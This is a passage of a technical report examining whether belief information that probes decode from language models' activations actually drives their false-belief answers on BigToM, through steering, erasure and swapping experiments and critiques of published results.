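# Testing whether decoded belief representations drive a language model's theory-of-mind answers

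## What do these experiments test, and why is decoding not enough?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict what they will say or do. The term goes back to a 1978 article by Premack and Woodruff about chimpanzees. Psychologists later built tests of it for children, and researchers have recently given the same tests to large language models. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word.

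Researchers can record every number a language model computes on the way to an answer, which they cannot do with a child. A simple classifier can often predict from those numbers what a character in a story believes. This does not show that the model uses this information, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. In further experiments, researchers therefore change the internal numbers and check whether the model's answers change as predicted.

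### Noor and the milk

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a version in which a child watches a character put an object in one place, sees the object move to another while the character is away, and then says where the character will look. The right answer is the original place, because the character missed the move. A child who only keeps track of where things are will name the new place.

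*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, a large set of such stories for testing language models. One of them is the example throughout this report. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it. While Noor is busy with something else, a coworker who didn't hear the request swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The question is whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. The correct answer is almond milk in the true-belief condition, where she sees the swap, and oat milk in the false-belief condition, where she doesn't.

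Gandhi and colleagues generated these items from a causal template with slots for the character's desire, action and belief, an event that changes the world, and what the character perceives of that event. GPT-4 wrote one sentence per slot. The researchers built 25 conditions from each of 200 filled templates, which gave 5,000 items. Some items require a model to predict what Noor will do next, or to infer what she must believe from what she did. Some state her initial belief and others omit it. If a prompt includes her belief, a model could get the false-belief version right by copying the stated belief that the pitcher holds oat milk. The items are useful for studying a model's internals because they come in pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite answers.

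Current models do well on false-belief tests. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 put about 100% of its probability on the container that fitted the character's belief. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that models trained to reason before answering are more robust to changes in the wording or the task. But Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, point out that correct answers don't show how a model reached them, because such stories are common in training text and a model could have memorised them or learned their usual pattern.

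Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) use the mirror test as an analogy in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. In that test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection, and if it reaches for its own forehead, the tester concludes that it recognises itself. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot would pass without recognising anything. Hu and colleagues use this example to distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them by the same computation. The experiments on belief representations test only whether some internal state that stands for Noor's belief drives the answer. If it does, the state counts as used, even if no human mind works that way.

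### What a probe reads

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each word position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own results to it:

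new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. For the words "does not see" to affect the answer about the milk, heads have to carry information from them to the last position, where the model scores candidates for the next word. An activation is a vector the model computes at a given layer and position, such as the residual stream or the output of a single head.

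A linear probe is a small classifier that takes an activation *x* and returns a probability, σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe in effect measures how far the activation lies along it.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained such probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They gave the model a BigToM story followed by a statement about the milk, and recorded each head's output at the last token. They labeled each case by whether the statement is true according to the protagonist and whether it is true according to an oracle who knows everything.

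| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains… | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | true | true |
| Yes | oat milk | false | false |
| No | almond milk | false | true |
| No | oat milk | true | false |

Many heads outside the earliest layers predicted the oracle label accurately. Most heads predicted the protagonist label no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on held-out cases.

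The best heads' 80% accuracy is higher than a linear probe could reach if those heads encoded only the raw facts of the story. A head that encoded only the oracle label would match the protagonist label in two of the table's four rows, and so would a head that encoded only whether Noor saw the swap. If a head encoded both separately, a linear probe could get at most three rows right, or 75%, because the protagonist label is true when those two facts agree and false when they differ, and no straight line separates those cases. The best heads therefore seem to carry something closer to Noor's point of view. This doesn't show that Mistral uses that information, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge before they turn to interventions. When asked directly, the same model answered only a third of the false-belief questions correctly.

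### Decodable but unused

A belief label can be decodable, then, without being used, and there are three ways for this to happen.

The probe may be decoding something that only correlates with belief. In the paired stories, for example, Noor's belief is false exactly when the text says "does not see", so a probe that picks up a trace of the negation will score 100% even if the model represents no beliefs. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in grammar, where a probe that seems to find "noun" or "verb" in the activations may really be detecting which word it is, from which the category follows. Testing on new stories with the same phrasing won't expose the problem, but testing on stories where the phrase appears and the belief is true can. BigToM has control stories in which something irrelevant happens instead of the swap, such as a musician starting to play, so Noor can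 miss the event and still be right about the milk.

The label may also be present in the model's activations without later layers using it. This is plausible because whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews evidence that the stream holds much more information than the model's next-word predictions reveal, including the correct answer in cases where the model gives a wrong one. Information can even reach the answer scores without affecting which answer the model gives. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) constructs a small example in which a label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model scores its two possible answers 0 and Z − 2. The second score is therefore −2 or −1, which reveals Z completely, but the first answer always scores higher.

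A probe may compute a label that the model never formed, by combining simpler information in the activation. Researchers usually worry about this with large, flexible probes. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the common view that a linear probe finds features the network uses, while a more complex one may infer features the network does not use. This is only a rule of thumb, and *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that the field has not agreed on how complex a probe should be.

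Even a linear probe can produce a label that a head does not encode, by combining other facts that it does. Besides their two-way probes, Zhu and colleagues trained a four-way probe that sorts cases into the four rows of the table. If a head encoded only whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, the four rows would be the corners of a square, and a linear four-way classifier could separate them with 100% accuracy. Anyone could then read Noor's belief off the classifier's output, even though the head did not encode her belief. High accuracy on the four-way label is therefore weaker evidence than the 80% accuracy on the protagonist label alone.

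A partial safeguard, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. They call the difference selectivity. A probe with 95% accuracy on belief labels and 55% on random labels has a selectivity of 40 points. If its accuracy on random labels were 90%, its selectivity would be 5 points, and its high accuracy on beliefs would mainly show that it can fit arbitrary labels. Selectivity can't rule out that the probe is reading something correlated with belief, or that the model's later layers ignore the information it decodes.

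### Changing the activation

An intervention directly tests whether the model uses the decoded information. The researcher runs the model on Noor's story, changes an activation at a chosen layer and position, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and compares the answer with the one from a run without the change.

To compare them, researchers mostly use the logit difference. A logit is the score that a model gives a candidate word before it turns scores into probabilities. The difference here is the logit of "oat" minus that of "almond", so a positive value means that the model favours oat. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a value of 3 makes oat about twenty times as likely as almond. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used this log ratio to test 41 models with public weights, which outside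 researchers can inspect. In 14 of them, the ratio shifted reliably with what the character knew. The best models chose the right location in 74.5% of passages, compared with 82.7% for people.

The effect of an intervention is the change in the logit difference, which Sahin and colleagues define so that a positive number always means movement towards the predicted answer. Suppose that in the false-belief story "oat" scores 12 and "almond" 9, and that an intervention meant to give Noor a true belief brings them to 10 and 11. Almond minus oat goes from −3 to +1, so the effect is +4 and the answer flips. If the intervention had only brought the difference to −1, the effect would have been +2 and the model would still have answered oat. Both the shift and the share of answers that flip are therefore useful. In the tiny example with scores 0 and Z − 2, switching Z moves the logit difference by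 one point but never changes the answer.

Whether the answer changes as predicted matters as much as the size of the change, because almost any large enough disturbance will spoil an answer. A model counts as using information when changing that information shifts the answer to the one the new information implies. If researchers change the representation of Noor's belief to almond and the model starts to favour "coffee", they have disrupted the model without showing that it uses that representation. For the same reason, they repeat the change with a control direction of equal size, which may be random, shuffled or unrelated.

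There are three families of interventions. Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to the activation *h*, giving *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. The direction can be the weights of a probe, or the average difference between activations from true-belief and false-belief stories. Steering tests sufficiency, meaning whether adding the belief direction is enough to change the model's answer.

Erasure removes the component of an activation *h* that lies along a probe's weights *w*. The new activation is *h* − (*h*·*w* / |*w*|²)*w*, and everything at right angles to *w* stays the same. This tests whether the information the probe reads is necessary, that is, whether the model still gets the answer without it. Erasing what a probe reads and then testing behaviour is called amnesic probing.

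Swapping, or interchange intervention, copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher runs the story in which Noor sees the swap, stores an activation, and inserts it at the matching place while the model processes the story in which she doesn't. If the activation carries her belief and later layers use it, the answer should change from oat to almond. Swapping also tests sufficiency. Its advantage over steering is that the model produced the inserted activation itself, on a real story, whereas a steered activation may be unlike anything that occurs in normal use.

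### A model with two coordinates

A toy model can show precisely how a belief being decodable from an activation differs from the belief being used to produce an answer. The model's activation is a pair (*a*, *b*). Both coordinates are +1 when Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk and −1 when she believes it holds almond milk. The answer score, oat minus almond, is 3*a*.

Probes on *a* and *b* are both right every time, and further probing can't tell the two apart. In a story where Noor believes oat, the score is +3. Flipping *a* to −1 lowers the score to −3, and the model answers almond. Flipping *b* instead leaves the score at +3, so the model uses only *a*, even though the belief can be decoded from both coordinates.

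Erasure gives the same result. Setting *a* to zero brings the score to 0, leaving the model with no preference, while setting *b* to zero has no effect. After *a* is erased, a probe on *b* still reads Noor's belief perfectly, even though the model can no longer answer the question.

Steering is less clear-cut. A probe trained on both coordinates will normally weight them equally, because they are equally good predictors, so its direction is (1, 1). Steering along this direction by subtracting 2 from each coordinate turns (+1, +1) into (−1, −1) and flips the answer. The probe's direction passes the test even though only one of the two coordinates affects the answer.

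A small change to the toy model makes erasure misleading. If the score is +3 whenever *a* + *b* is positive and −3 whenever it is negative, erasing either coordinate leaves the score at +3, because the other keeps the sum positive. From either result, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the erased coordinate. The researcher would have to erase both at once to make the answer disappear. Barez and colleagues warn that real models can have the same problem, since redundant copies of a piece of information can keep behaviour intact after an erasure.

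## Does steering along a belief direction change a model's answers?

Steering changes a model's answers, often by a lot. In an early experiment, adding a fixed vector to a few attention heads doubled a model's accuracy on false-belief questions. It is harder to establish what the vector changed. If it makes the model answer "oat milk" more often in every story, it will also raise the model's score on false-belief stories where "oat milk" is correct, whether or not the model keeps track of what the character saw.

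### Steering the attention heads

Zhu and colleagues ran that experiment on the model they had probed, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, another small open model. They used inference-time intervention, a method that Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to make models more truthful. In their tests, it raised the truthfulness of a model called Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1%, with a trade-off in helpfulness.

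The method starts from probes on every attention head. The researcher picks the heads whose probes are most accurate, 16 of them in Mistral's case, and changes their output each time the model predicts a token:

new head output = old head output + *α* · *σ* · *θ*

Here *θ* is the direction to push in, usually taken from the head's probe. *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, so heads that normally vary more get a larger push. *α* sets the overall strength. With *σ* = 0.2 and *α* = 15, the edit adds 3*θ*.

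Zhu and colleagues compared four steering directions. The first was random. The second came from the protagonist probe and pointed towards "this statement is true for Noor". The third was the oracle probe's direction, reversed to point towards "this statement is false in reality". The fourth, the joint direction, came from the four-way probe and pointed towards "true for Noor and false in reality". When Noor has missed the swap, the statement that the pitcher holds oat milk fits this last description.

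The edited models were tested on BigToM's Forward Belief task, in which a model reads what a character saw and chooses what she believes from two lettered options. The test has 100 stories, each with a true-belief and a false-belief version, and none mentions the character's initial belief. The "both" score is the share of stories for which the model answers both versions correctly.

| Direction added to Mistral | True belief | False belief | Both |
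|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Protagonist | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Oracle, reversed | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Joint | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The joint direction doubled false-belief accuracy and nearly doubled the "both" score. It did not damage Mistral's general performance, since the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 57.5 to 57.7. The random direction had almost no effect, so disturbing these heads is not enough to produce the gain. However, this control is imperfect because *σ* depends on the direction, so the random edits may have been smaller than the joint ones.

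### Why the protagonist direction did nothing

The protagonist direction gave the odd result in the table. It should represent Noor's belief, and a probe can decode that belief, but steering along the direction changed nothing.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the oracle signal overpowers the protagonist signal. Their probe results give this some support. When they retrained the probes on 100 random splits of the data, the best oracle head averaged 97.8% accuracy and the best protagonist head 78.3%. The protagonist result is barely above the 75% that a linear probe could reach on a head that encoded only the facts of the story and what Noor saw. The edits also went into different layers, with the ten best protagonist heads all in layer 10 and the ten best joint heads in layers 12 to 16.

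There is a further explanation in the labels themselves. Let *s* be +1 when a statement names the original state of the world (oat) and −1 when it names the current state (almond). Let *u* be +1 when Noor missed the swap and −1 when she saw it. In terms of these two numbers:

- a statement is true for Noor when *s* · *u* = +1
- a statement is false for the oracle when *s* = +1
- the joint label equals (1 + *s* + *u* + *s* · *u*) / 4, which is 1 when both numbers are +1 and 0 otherwise

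The reversed oracle direction therefore pushes the model towards the original state, oat, in every story. The joint direction contains the same push, mixed with "Noor didn't see" and "true for Noor". Of the three, only the protagonist direction has no built-in bias towards oat or almond, because its label is true equally often for each. A constant push towards "true for Noor" favours neither option when the model has to choose between two that are both in the prompt.

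A real probe will not mix these terms in exactly those proportions, since its weights depend on what the head encodes. But the pattern in the table fits, because the two directions that changed Mistral's answers both contain a push towards oat, and the one that isolates Noor's belief did not change them. The protagonist direction's lack of effect is therefore weak evidence that Mistral does not use her belief, since a model could use a belief representation constantly and still give the same answers after that particular push.

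*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also found that a well-decoded signal failed to steer. A nonlinear probe predicted how firmly an agent had settled on its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on new cases. Adding a direction associated with an action moved the agent to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of equal length. This null result is hard to interpret too, because no direction was known to steer that model, so the paper couldn't check that the method could have worked.

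### A shifted bias or better tracking?

DeepSeek's results provide a test of the suspicion that steering mainly pushes the model towards the original state. Steering along the joint direction raised its false-belief accuracy from 0.47 to 0.74 but lowered its true-belief accuracy from 0.73 to 0.63. The "both" score barely changed, rising from 0.37 to 0.38.

With 100 stories, these three scores determine how many stories fall into each of four groups. For example, if DeepSeek's true-belief accuracy is 0.73 and its "both" score is 0.37, it gets only the true-belief version right in 36 stories. In both versions of those stories, it gives the current state of the world as the character's belief. In Noor's story, that means answering almond whether or not she saw the swap.

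| | Both right | Only true belief right ("almond" both times) | Only false belief right ("oat" both times) | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no steering | 31 | 64 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral, joint direction | 58 | 27 | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek, no steering | 37 | 36 | 10 | 17 |
| DeepSeek, joint direction | 38 | 25 | 36 | 1 |

Better belief tracking would move stories into the first column, but on DeepSeek that column gained only one story. The third column changed much more. The number of stories in which the model gives the original state regardless of what the character saw rose from 10 to 36. Steering therefore changed which answer DeepSeek tends to give, but left it about as likely as before to get both versions of a story right. False-belief accuracy alone would not reveal this. Neither would the average of the two accuracies, which rose from 0.60 to 0.69, mostly because the stories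 with both versions wrong disappeared.

On Mistral the first column grew from 31 to 58. Better tracking could explain this, but so could a shift in bias, because steering adds the same vector in every story. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) names this as a major limitation of such methods, since the edit doesn't depend on how strongly the model already shows the behaviour. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) says it is unclear exactly why steering works, but models it as a shift in the odds a model gives to a concept. So suppose that steering adds a constant to the model's preference for the original state over the current one.

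Suppose also that this preference follows a bell curve across stories of each type, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model names the original state whenever the preference is above zero. Unsteered Mistral names the original state in 33% of false-belief stories and 5% of true-belief ones, so the curves must be centred at −0.44 and −1.64 respectively. Adding 0.85 to every story moves the centres to 0.41 and −0.79, and the model then names the original state in 66% of false-belief stories and 21% of true-belief ones. This shift reproduces the whole gain on false beliefs, although it contains no information about what the character saw. The predicted true-belief accuracy is 0.79, while Zhu and colleagues measured 0.85, so better tracking can explain at most six in a hundred true-belief stories.

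Even those six may come from the grading. Zhu and colleagues print every answer that steering changed. In 13 of the 33 false-belief answers that steering corrected, unsteered Mistral had chosen the wrong letter but written the right belief next to it. For instance, in a story about a fisherman who missed an approaching storm, it chose the option for "storm approaching" but wrote that he believes the weather is perfect for sailing. In three of the ten true-belief answers that steering spoiled, including the one about Noor, the model gave the right letter but didn't write out the answer, so the grader rejected it. If those 16 answers are graded by what the model meant, Mistral's false-belief accuracy before steering is 0.46 instead of 0.33, and its true-belief accuracy after steering is 0.88. The constant push then predicts a true-belief accuracy of 0.87, which leaves little for better tracking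 to explain. This regrading covers only the answers that changed, because the others aren't in print.

The direction of the changes supports the same conclusion. Steering actually reversed seven true-belief answers on Mistral, and all seven changed to the original state. Some of them include a time marker. For example, Hiro watched the wind snap the branches off his bonsai, but the steered model wrote that he believes the tree has overgrown branches, "(initially)".

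A constant push can raise the "both" score only if the model's preferences already differ between stories in which the character saw the change and stories in which she missed it. Mistral's preferences did differ, but a strong bias towards the current state hid the difference until steering removed that bias. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that information about what Noor saw reaches Mistral's answer scores, but much weaker evidence that the steered direction carries it there.

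DeepSeek also shows a bias towards option a. Of its 59 changed answers, 56 went from option b to option a. In 45 of the 59, option a was also the original state, so a bias towards either would explain the change. In the other 14, the original state was option b, and the answer moved to option a in 11 cases and to option b in three. Steering seems to have pushed DeepSeek towards option a at least as much as towards anyone's belief. Mistral shows no such pattern, with 18 of its 33 corrections going to option a and 15 to option b.

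### Transfer to other questions

If the joint direction stands for belief, it should also work on questions that depend on belief in other ways. Zhu and colleagues tested the direction from the Forward Belief task on two other tasks. In Forward Action, the model predicts whether Noor will make the cappuccino with the milk in the pitcher or fetch more oat milk. In Backward Belief, the story describes what she does next but leaves out whether she saw the swap, and the model has to infer what she believes.

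| | Action: true | Action: false | Action: both | Backward: true | Backward: false | Backward: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, transferred direction | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek, transferred direction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Random directions again had little effect, except that DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy on actions fell six points. On Forward Action, the transferred direction raised false-belief accuracy by about ten points and lowered true-belief accuracy by two. On Backward Belief, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Mistral's accuracy rose 16 points on false beliefs and fell 18 on true ones, while DeepSeek's rose seven and fell seven.

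The direction also raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0% on ToMi, an older set of stories in which people move objects between containers, so its effect is not tied to the wording of BigToM. The direction could still be pushing answers towards the original state in general, since that is always the right answer in false-belief stories of this kind.

### One vector for a whole layer

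In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) extended this work to twelve models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, six from the Llama-2 family and six from Pythia. They probed the residual stream instead of single heads.

Oracle beliefs were easy to decode in every model, and probes reached 95% accuracy even on the smallest Pythia model. Protagonist beliefs became decodable only in the middle layers, and accuracy varied widely between models. Probes reached about 80% on Llama-2-13B and about 60% on Pythia-12B, which was trained on far less text. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the smaller models but made little difference at 70 billion parameters. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results from attention heads in models that process both images and text.

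In two checks by Bortoletto and colleagues, probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, and probes given only the few directions along which the activations vary most kept most of their accuracy. The large probes had therefore not just memorised their examples, though they could still have been detecting something that correlates with belief, such as the words "does not see".

The protagonist probes were also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Their accuracy fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the belief statement or added an irrelevant statement after it, and rose when the story stated Noor's initial belief. Oracle probes stayed near 95% accuracy even with the irrelevant statement. Most surprisingly, adding "In the end" to the belief statement lowered the protagonist probes' accuracy. Noor starts every story believing that the pitcher holds oat milk,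 so the phrase should have helped by making clear which moment the statement is about. If the decoded direction depends this much on phrasing, a vector taken from one kind of prompt may have a different effect in another.

For steering, they used contrastive activation addition, which *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced. It needs no probes. The researcher takes many prompts *p*, each with a right completion *c*⁺ and a wrong completion *c*⁻, records the activation *a* at a given layer for both, and averages the difference:

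*v* = average of [ *a*(*p*, *c*⁺) − *a*(*p*, *c*⁻) ]

Averaging over many pairs reduces noise from individual stories. The researcher then adds *αv* to the residual stream at every position after the prompt.

The gains were far larger than with inference-time intervention. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the best case, true-belief accuracy on Forward Belief rose from 84 to 97, false-belief accuracy from 56 to 94 and the "both" score from 47 to 91. All three figures come from the same vector at the same strength and layer. A push towards oat or towards almond would raise one accuracy at the expense of the other, so it cannot explain these gains. With steering, the model answers both versions correctly in 91% of stories, only the true-belief version in 6% and only the false-belief version in 3%, and it gets both wrong in none. The vector's effect in this model is therefore different from the shift that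 the joint direction caused in DeepSeek.

Most of the other results can't be broken down this way, because Bortoletto and colleagues report a different strength and layer for each score. Llama-2-70B reached 99 on true beliefs with a vector in layer 16, 97 on false beliefs with one in layer 19, and 95 on "both" with one in layer 18, so the three scores come from three different edits. The "both" score is still informative, because it requires a single edited model to answer both versions of each story correctly. It rose from 78 to 95.

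### The identical scores of 44

Without steering, Llama-2-7B and the Pythia models with 1, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters all scored 44 on true beliefs, false beliefs and "both" in each of the three tasks.

For all three scores to be equal, a model must get both versions right in 44% of stories and both wrong in the rest. A model that guessed at random would get both right about 25% of the time. A model that always answered "oat" would get half of the questions right but never both versions of a story. A model that always answered "a" would fit the pattern if the correct letter were the same in both versions of each story, because it would get both right when that letter was "a" and both wrong otherwise. In the answers that Zhu and colleagues print, every story that appears in both versions does have the same correct letter in each, because the options swap places when the correct belief changes.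 Bortoletto and colleagues used the same split of the stories.

The scores of 44 are therefore what a model would get without reading the story. Inference-time intervention moved many of these scores from 44 to 54, which Bortoletto and colleagues count as an improvement of ten points. A model that switched from always choosing one letter to always choosing the other would show about the same rise. The two letters' shares of the correct answers should add up to 100, but 44 and 54 add up to 98, so this explanation may be incomplete. After contrastive steering, the "both" scores of these four models lie between 54 and 56 on every task. A model could do as well by always choosing the same letter, so there is no sign that steering improved belief tracking in these four models, which are a third of those tested.

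The "both" score therefore does not detect models that always pick the same letter, although it is meant to detect models that give the same answer whatever the story. Randomising the option order separately for each version would fix this.

### Belief or correctness?

Steering does improve the larger Llama models' answers, but it is unclear what the vector represents. Bortoletto and colleagues describe it as the direction of taking another agent's perspective, although it is constructed as the average difference between right and wrong answers.

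In the notation used earlier, the right answer names the current state in a true-belief story (*s* = −1) and the original state in a false-belief story (*s* = +1). If the pairs come equally from both kinds of story, these differences cancel, so the vector isn't biased toward oat or almond. Whether Noor saw the swap (*u*) is the same for both completions, so it cancels too. This leaves *s* · *u*, the label "true for Noor". Because every question in the training set is about the character's belief, this label matches the label "correct answer" on every pair, and averaging over more pairs cannot separate the two.

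A question about the milk itself would help distinguish a vector that stands for correctness from one that stands for Noor's perspective. In the false-belief story, the correct answer to "What does the pitcher contain?" is almond, but Noor would answer oat. Steering should push the model towards almond if the vector stands for correctness and towards oat if it stands for Noor's perspective. Bortoletto and colleagues did not run this test.

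They did run the vector on BigToM's control stories, in which nobody swaps the milk, and report that accuracy rose in all twelve models. A rise there would fit a correctness vector as well as a belief vector. But the control scores can't count as separate evidence for either, because every model's scores before and after steering, and its steering strength and layer, are identical to those for true-belief stories on the main task. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the table probably repeats the true-belief results.

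The transfer results are impressive but a little suspicious. A vector from Forward Belief raised Llama-2-13B-chat's "both" score on Backward Belief from 31 to 87, but its score on Forward Action only from 38 to 54. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the much stronger GPT-4 scores 40 on Backward Belief without steering. Backward Belief has the same answer options about Noor's belief as Forward Belief, word for word, while the options in Forward Action describe what she does. A vector that carried her belief should help with both tasks, so the smaller gain on Forward Action suggests that part of the effect depends on the form of the answer.

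Average differences often capture more than the researcher intended. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tested a vector computed as the average difference between answers in which a model claims to be conscious and answers in which it denies it. In Qwen3.5-9B, adding the vector rather than subtracting it raised ratings of mental attributes, such as having feelings, by 3.5 points on a scale from 0 to 9. It raised ratings of plainly false non-mental attributes, such as holding a passport, by 3.4 points, so the vector was not specific to consciousness. Steering did not affect general knowledge, so a standard check for damage would have missed this. The experimenters drew no conclusions from the vector.

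The usual protection against this is to test control directions too, but Bortoletto and colleagues ran no such controls for steering. They used shuffled labels only to test the probes. They never steered with a random vector of the same length, or with one computed after shuffling which completions count as right. Such controls are especially important here because they report the best strength and layer for each score. With 80 layers to choose from in the largest models, some edits will look good by chance, so a fair comparison would also search for the random vector's best strength and layer.

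Sahin and colleagues, who also steered with directions taken from photographs and code, show how much such controls can matter. They added a false-belief direction to true-belief prompts, which should cause wrong answers, and accuracy fell to 64.4%. Accuracy was 85.8% with a random direction of equal length, 78.2% with a direction from shuffled labels, and 97.8% with a direction from heads they had not selected. The real direction had the largest effect, as expected if it carries something relevant. But the meaningless direction from shuffled labels lowered accuracy more than half as much, if 97.8% is taken as the undisturbed level. When they removed the false-belief direction from false-belief prompts, accuracy was 94.2%, against 94.7% for a random direction, so the removal had no effect specific to that direction.

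### Does emotional processing explain the gain?

In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) investigated why contrastive steering works. When they applied it to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, accuracy on 1,000 false-belief questions from BigToM rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. They attribute the gain to emotional processing.

The gain is hard to interpret. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%, and the steered model still scores below that. An unsteered accuracy of 32.5% means that Gemma tended to choose the answer matching the current state of the world, so any edit that weakened this tendency, even random noise, would raise the score. Replacing four in five answers with coin flips would have raised accuracy to about the same level, but it would have corrected about 270 answers and spoiled about 130. Chulo and Joshi report 217 corrected, which implies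 about 75 spoiled, so steering did something more systematic than adding noise. But they scored no true-belief stories, so a simple push towards the original state explains the gain as well as better belief tracking does. They also ran no control vector.

For the emotional explanation, Chulo and Joshi trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions", such as questioning an assumption, generating a hypothesis or identifying an emotion. Gemma itself generated the training examples, 700 short first-person passages for each action. For each action, they counted the layers between 10 and 20 in which its probe fired, with and without steering. Steering raised the count by an average of 1.73 layers for identifying emotions and 1.63 for generating hypotheses. The count fell by 1.24 layers for questioning and 1.13 for looking for the single best solution. They conclude that emotional understanding, rather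 than analytical reasoning, mediates the model's success.

The categories are debatable. Generating hypotheses, which is classed as creative, rose almost as much as identifying emotions. "Taking another's perspective" is classed as analytical, though it is the action closest to theory of mind. The probes were also applied to text unlike their training data, since BigToM's stories are in the third person and contain little emotion.

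A more basic problem is that a steering vector can raise a probe's reading directly. If a probe's weights are *w* and the researcher adds *αv* to the activation *h*, the probe's score before the sigmoid changes from *w*·*h* + *b* to *w*·*h* + *b* + *α*(*w*·*v*). The increase is the same for every story because it doesn't depend on *h*. Chulo and Joshi computed steering vectors for layers 14 to 30 and read the probes in layers 10 to 20, so the two ranges overlap at layers 14 to 20. A higher emotion reading in those layers may mean only that the steering vector points partly along the emotion probe's direction. The model may not have processed anything emotional, and later layers may not have responded to that part of the vector.

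Probing steered activations can show which decodable features change along with the answers, but a researcher has to intervene on a feature to show that it mediates the effect. One way is to erase the emotion probe's direction from the steering vector and prevent later layers from rebuilding it. If emotional processing is responsible, most of the 14-point gain should disappear. Another is to add the emotion direction alone and check whether false-belief accuracy rises without a matching loss on true beliefs. Sahin and colleagues ran a similar test on attention heads. They left the steering on, restored certain heads' queries (the vectors that determine which earlier words a head attends to) to their unsteered values, and checked whether the answers moved back. Chulo and Joshi did not intervene on any of the features they measured, so their emotional explanation remains a hypothesis.

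## Does erasing belief information damage the answers?

No published experiment appears to have used amnesic probing, an erasure method developed on grammar, to remove information about another agent's belief. Theory-of-mind researchers have used cruder methods, altering a small share of a model's weights or switching off some of its units. Both methods lower scores on theory-of-mind questions, but also on tasks unrelated to beliefs. The grammar experiments show why such damage is hard to interpret and what an erasure test on Noor's belief would have to get right.

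### Amnesic probing step by step

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested BERT, an older language model that fills in words using the text on both sides. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a label from the activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too, until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.
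4. Pass the erased activations to the rest of the model and measure how much worse it does its task.

The first three steps make up iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For a probe whose weights *w* have length 1, the erasure formula given earlier amounts to multiplying each activation by *P* = *I* − *ww*ᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix. Take an activation *h* = (1, 1) and a probe with *w* = (0.8, 0.6):

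*w*·*h* = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4

*Ph* = (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.12, 0.16)

The probe's reading of the new activation is 0.8 × (−0.12) + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0. The reading is also zero for every other activation, so this probe can no longer distinguish any two cases. Because each activation in this example has only two numbers, a second round would reduce every activation to zero. BERT's activations have 768 numbers, so many rounds are possible.

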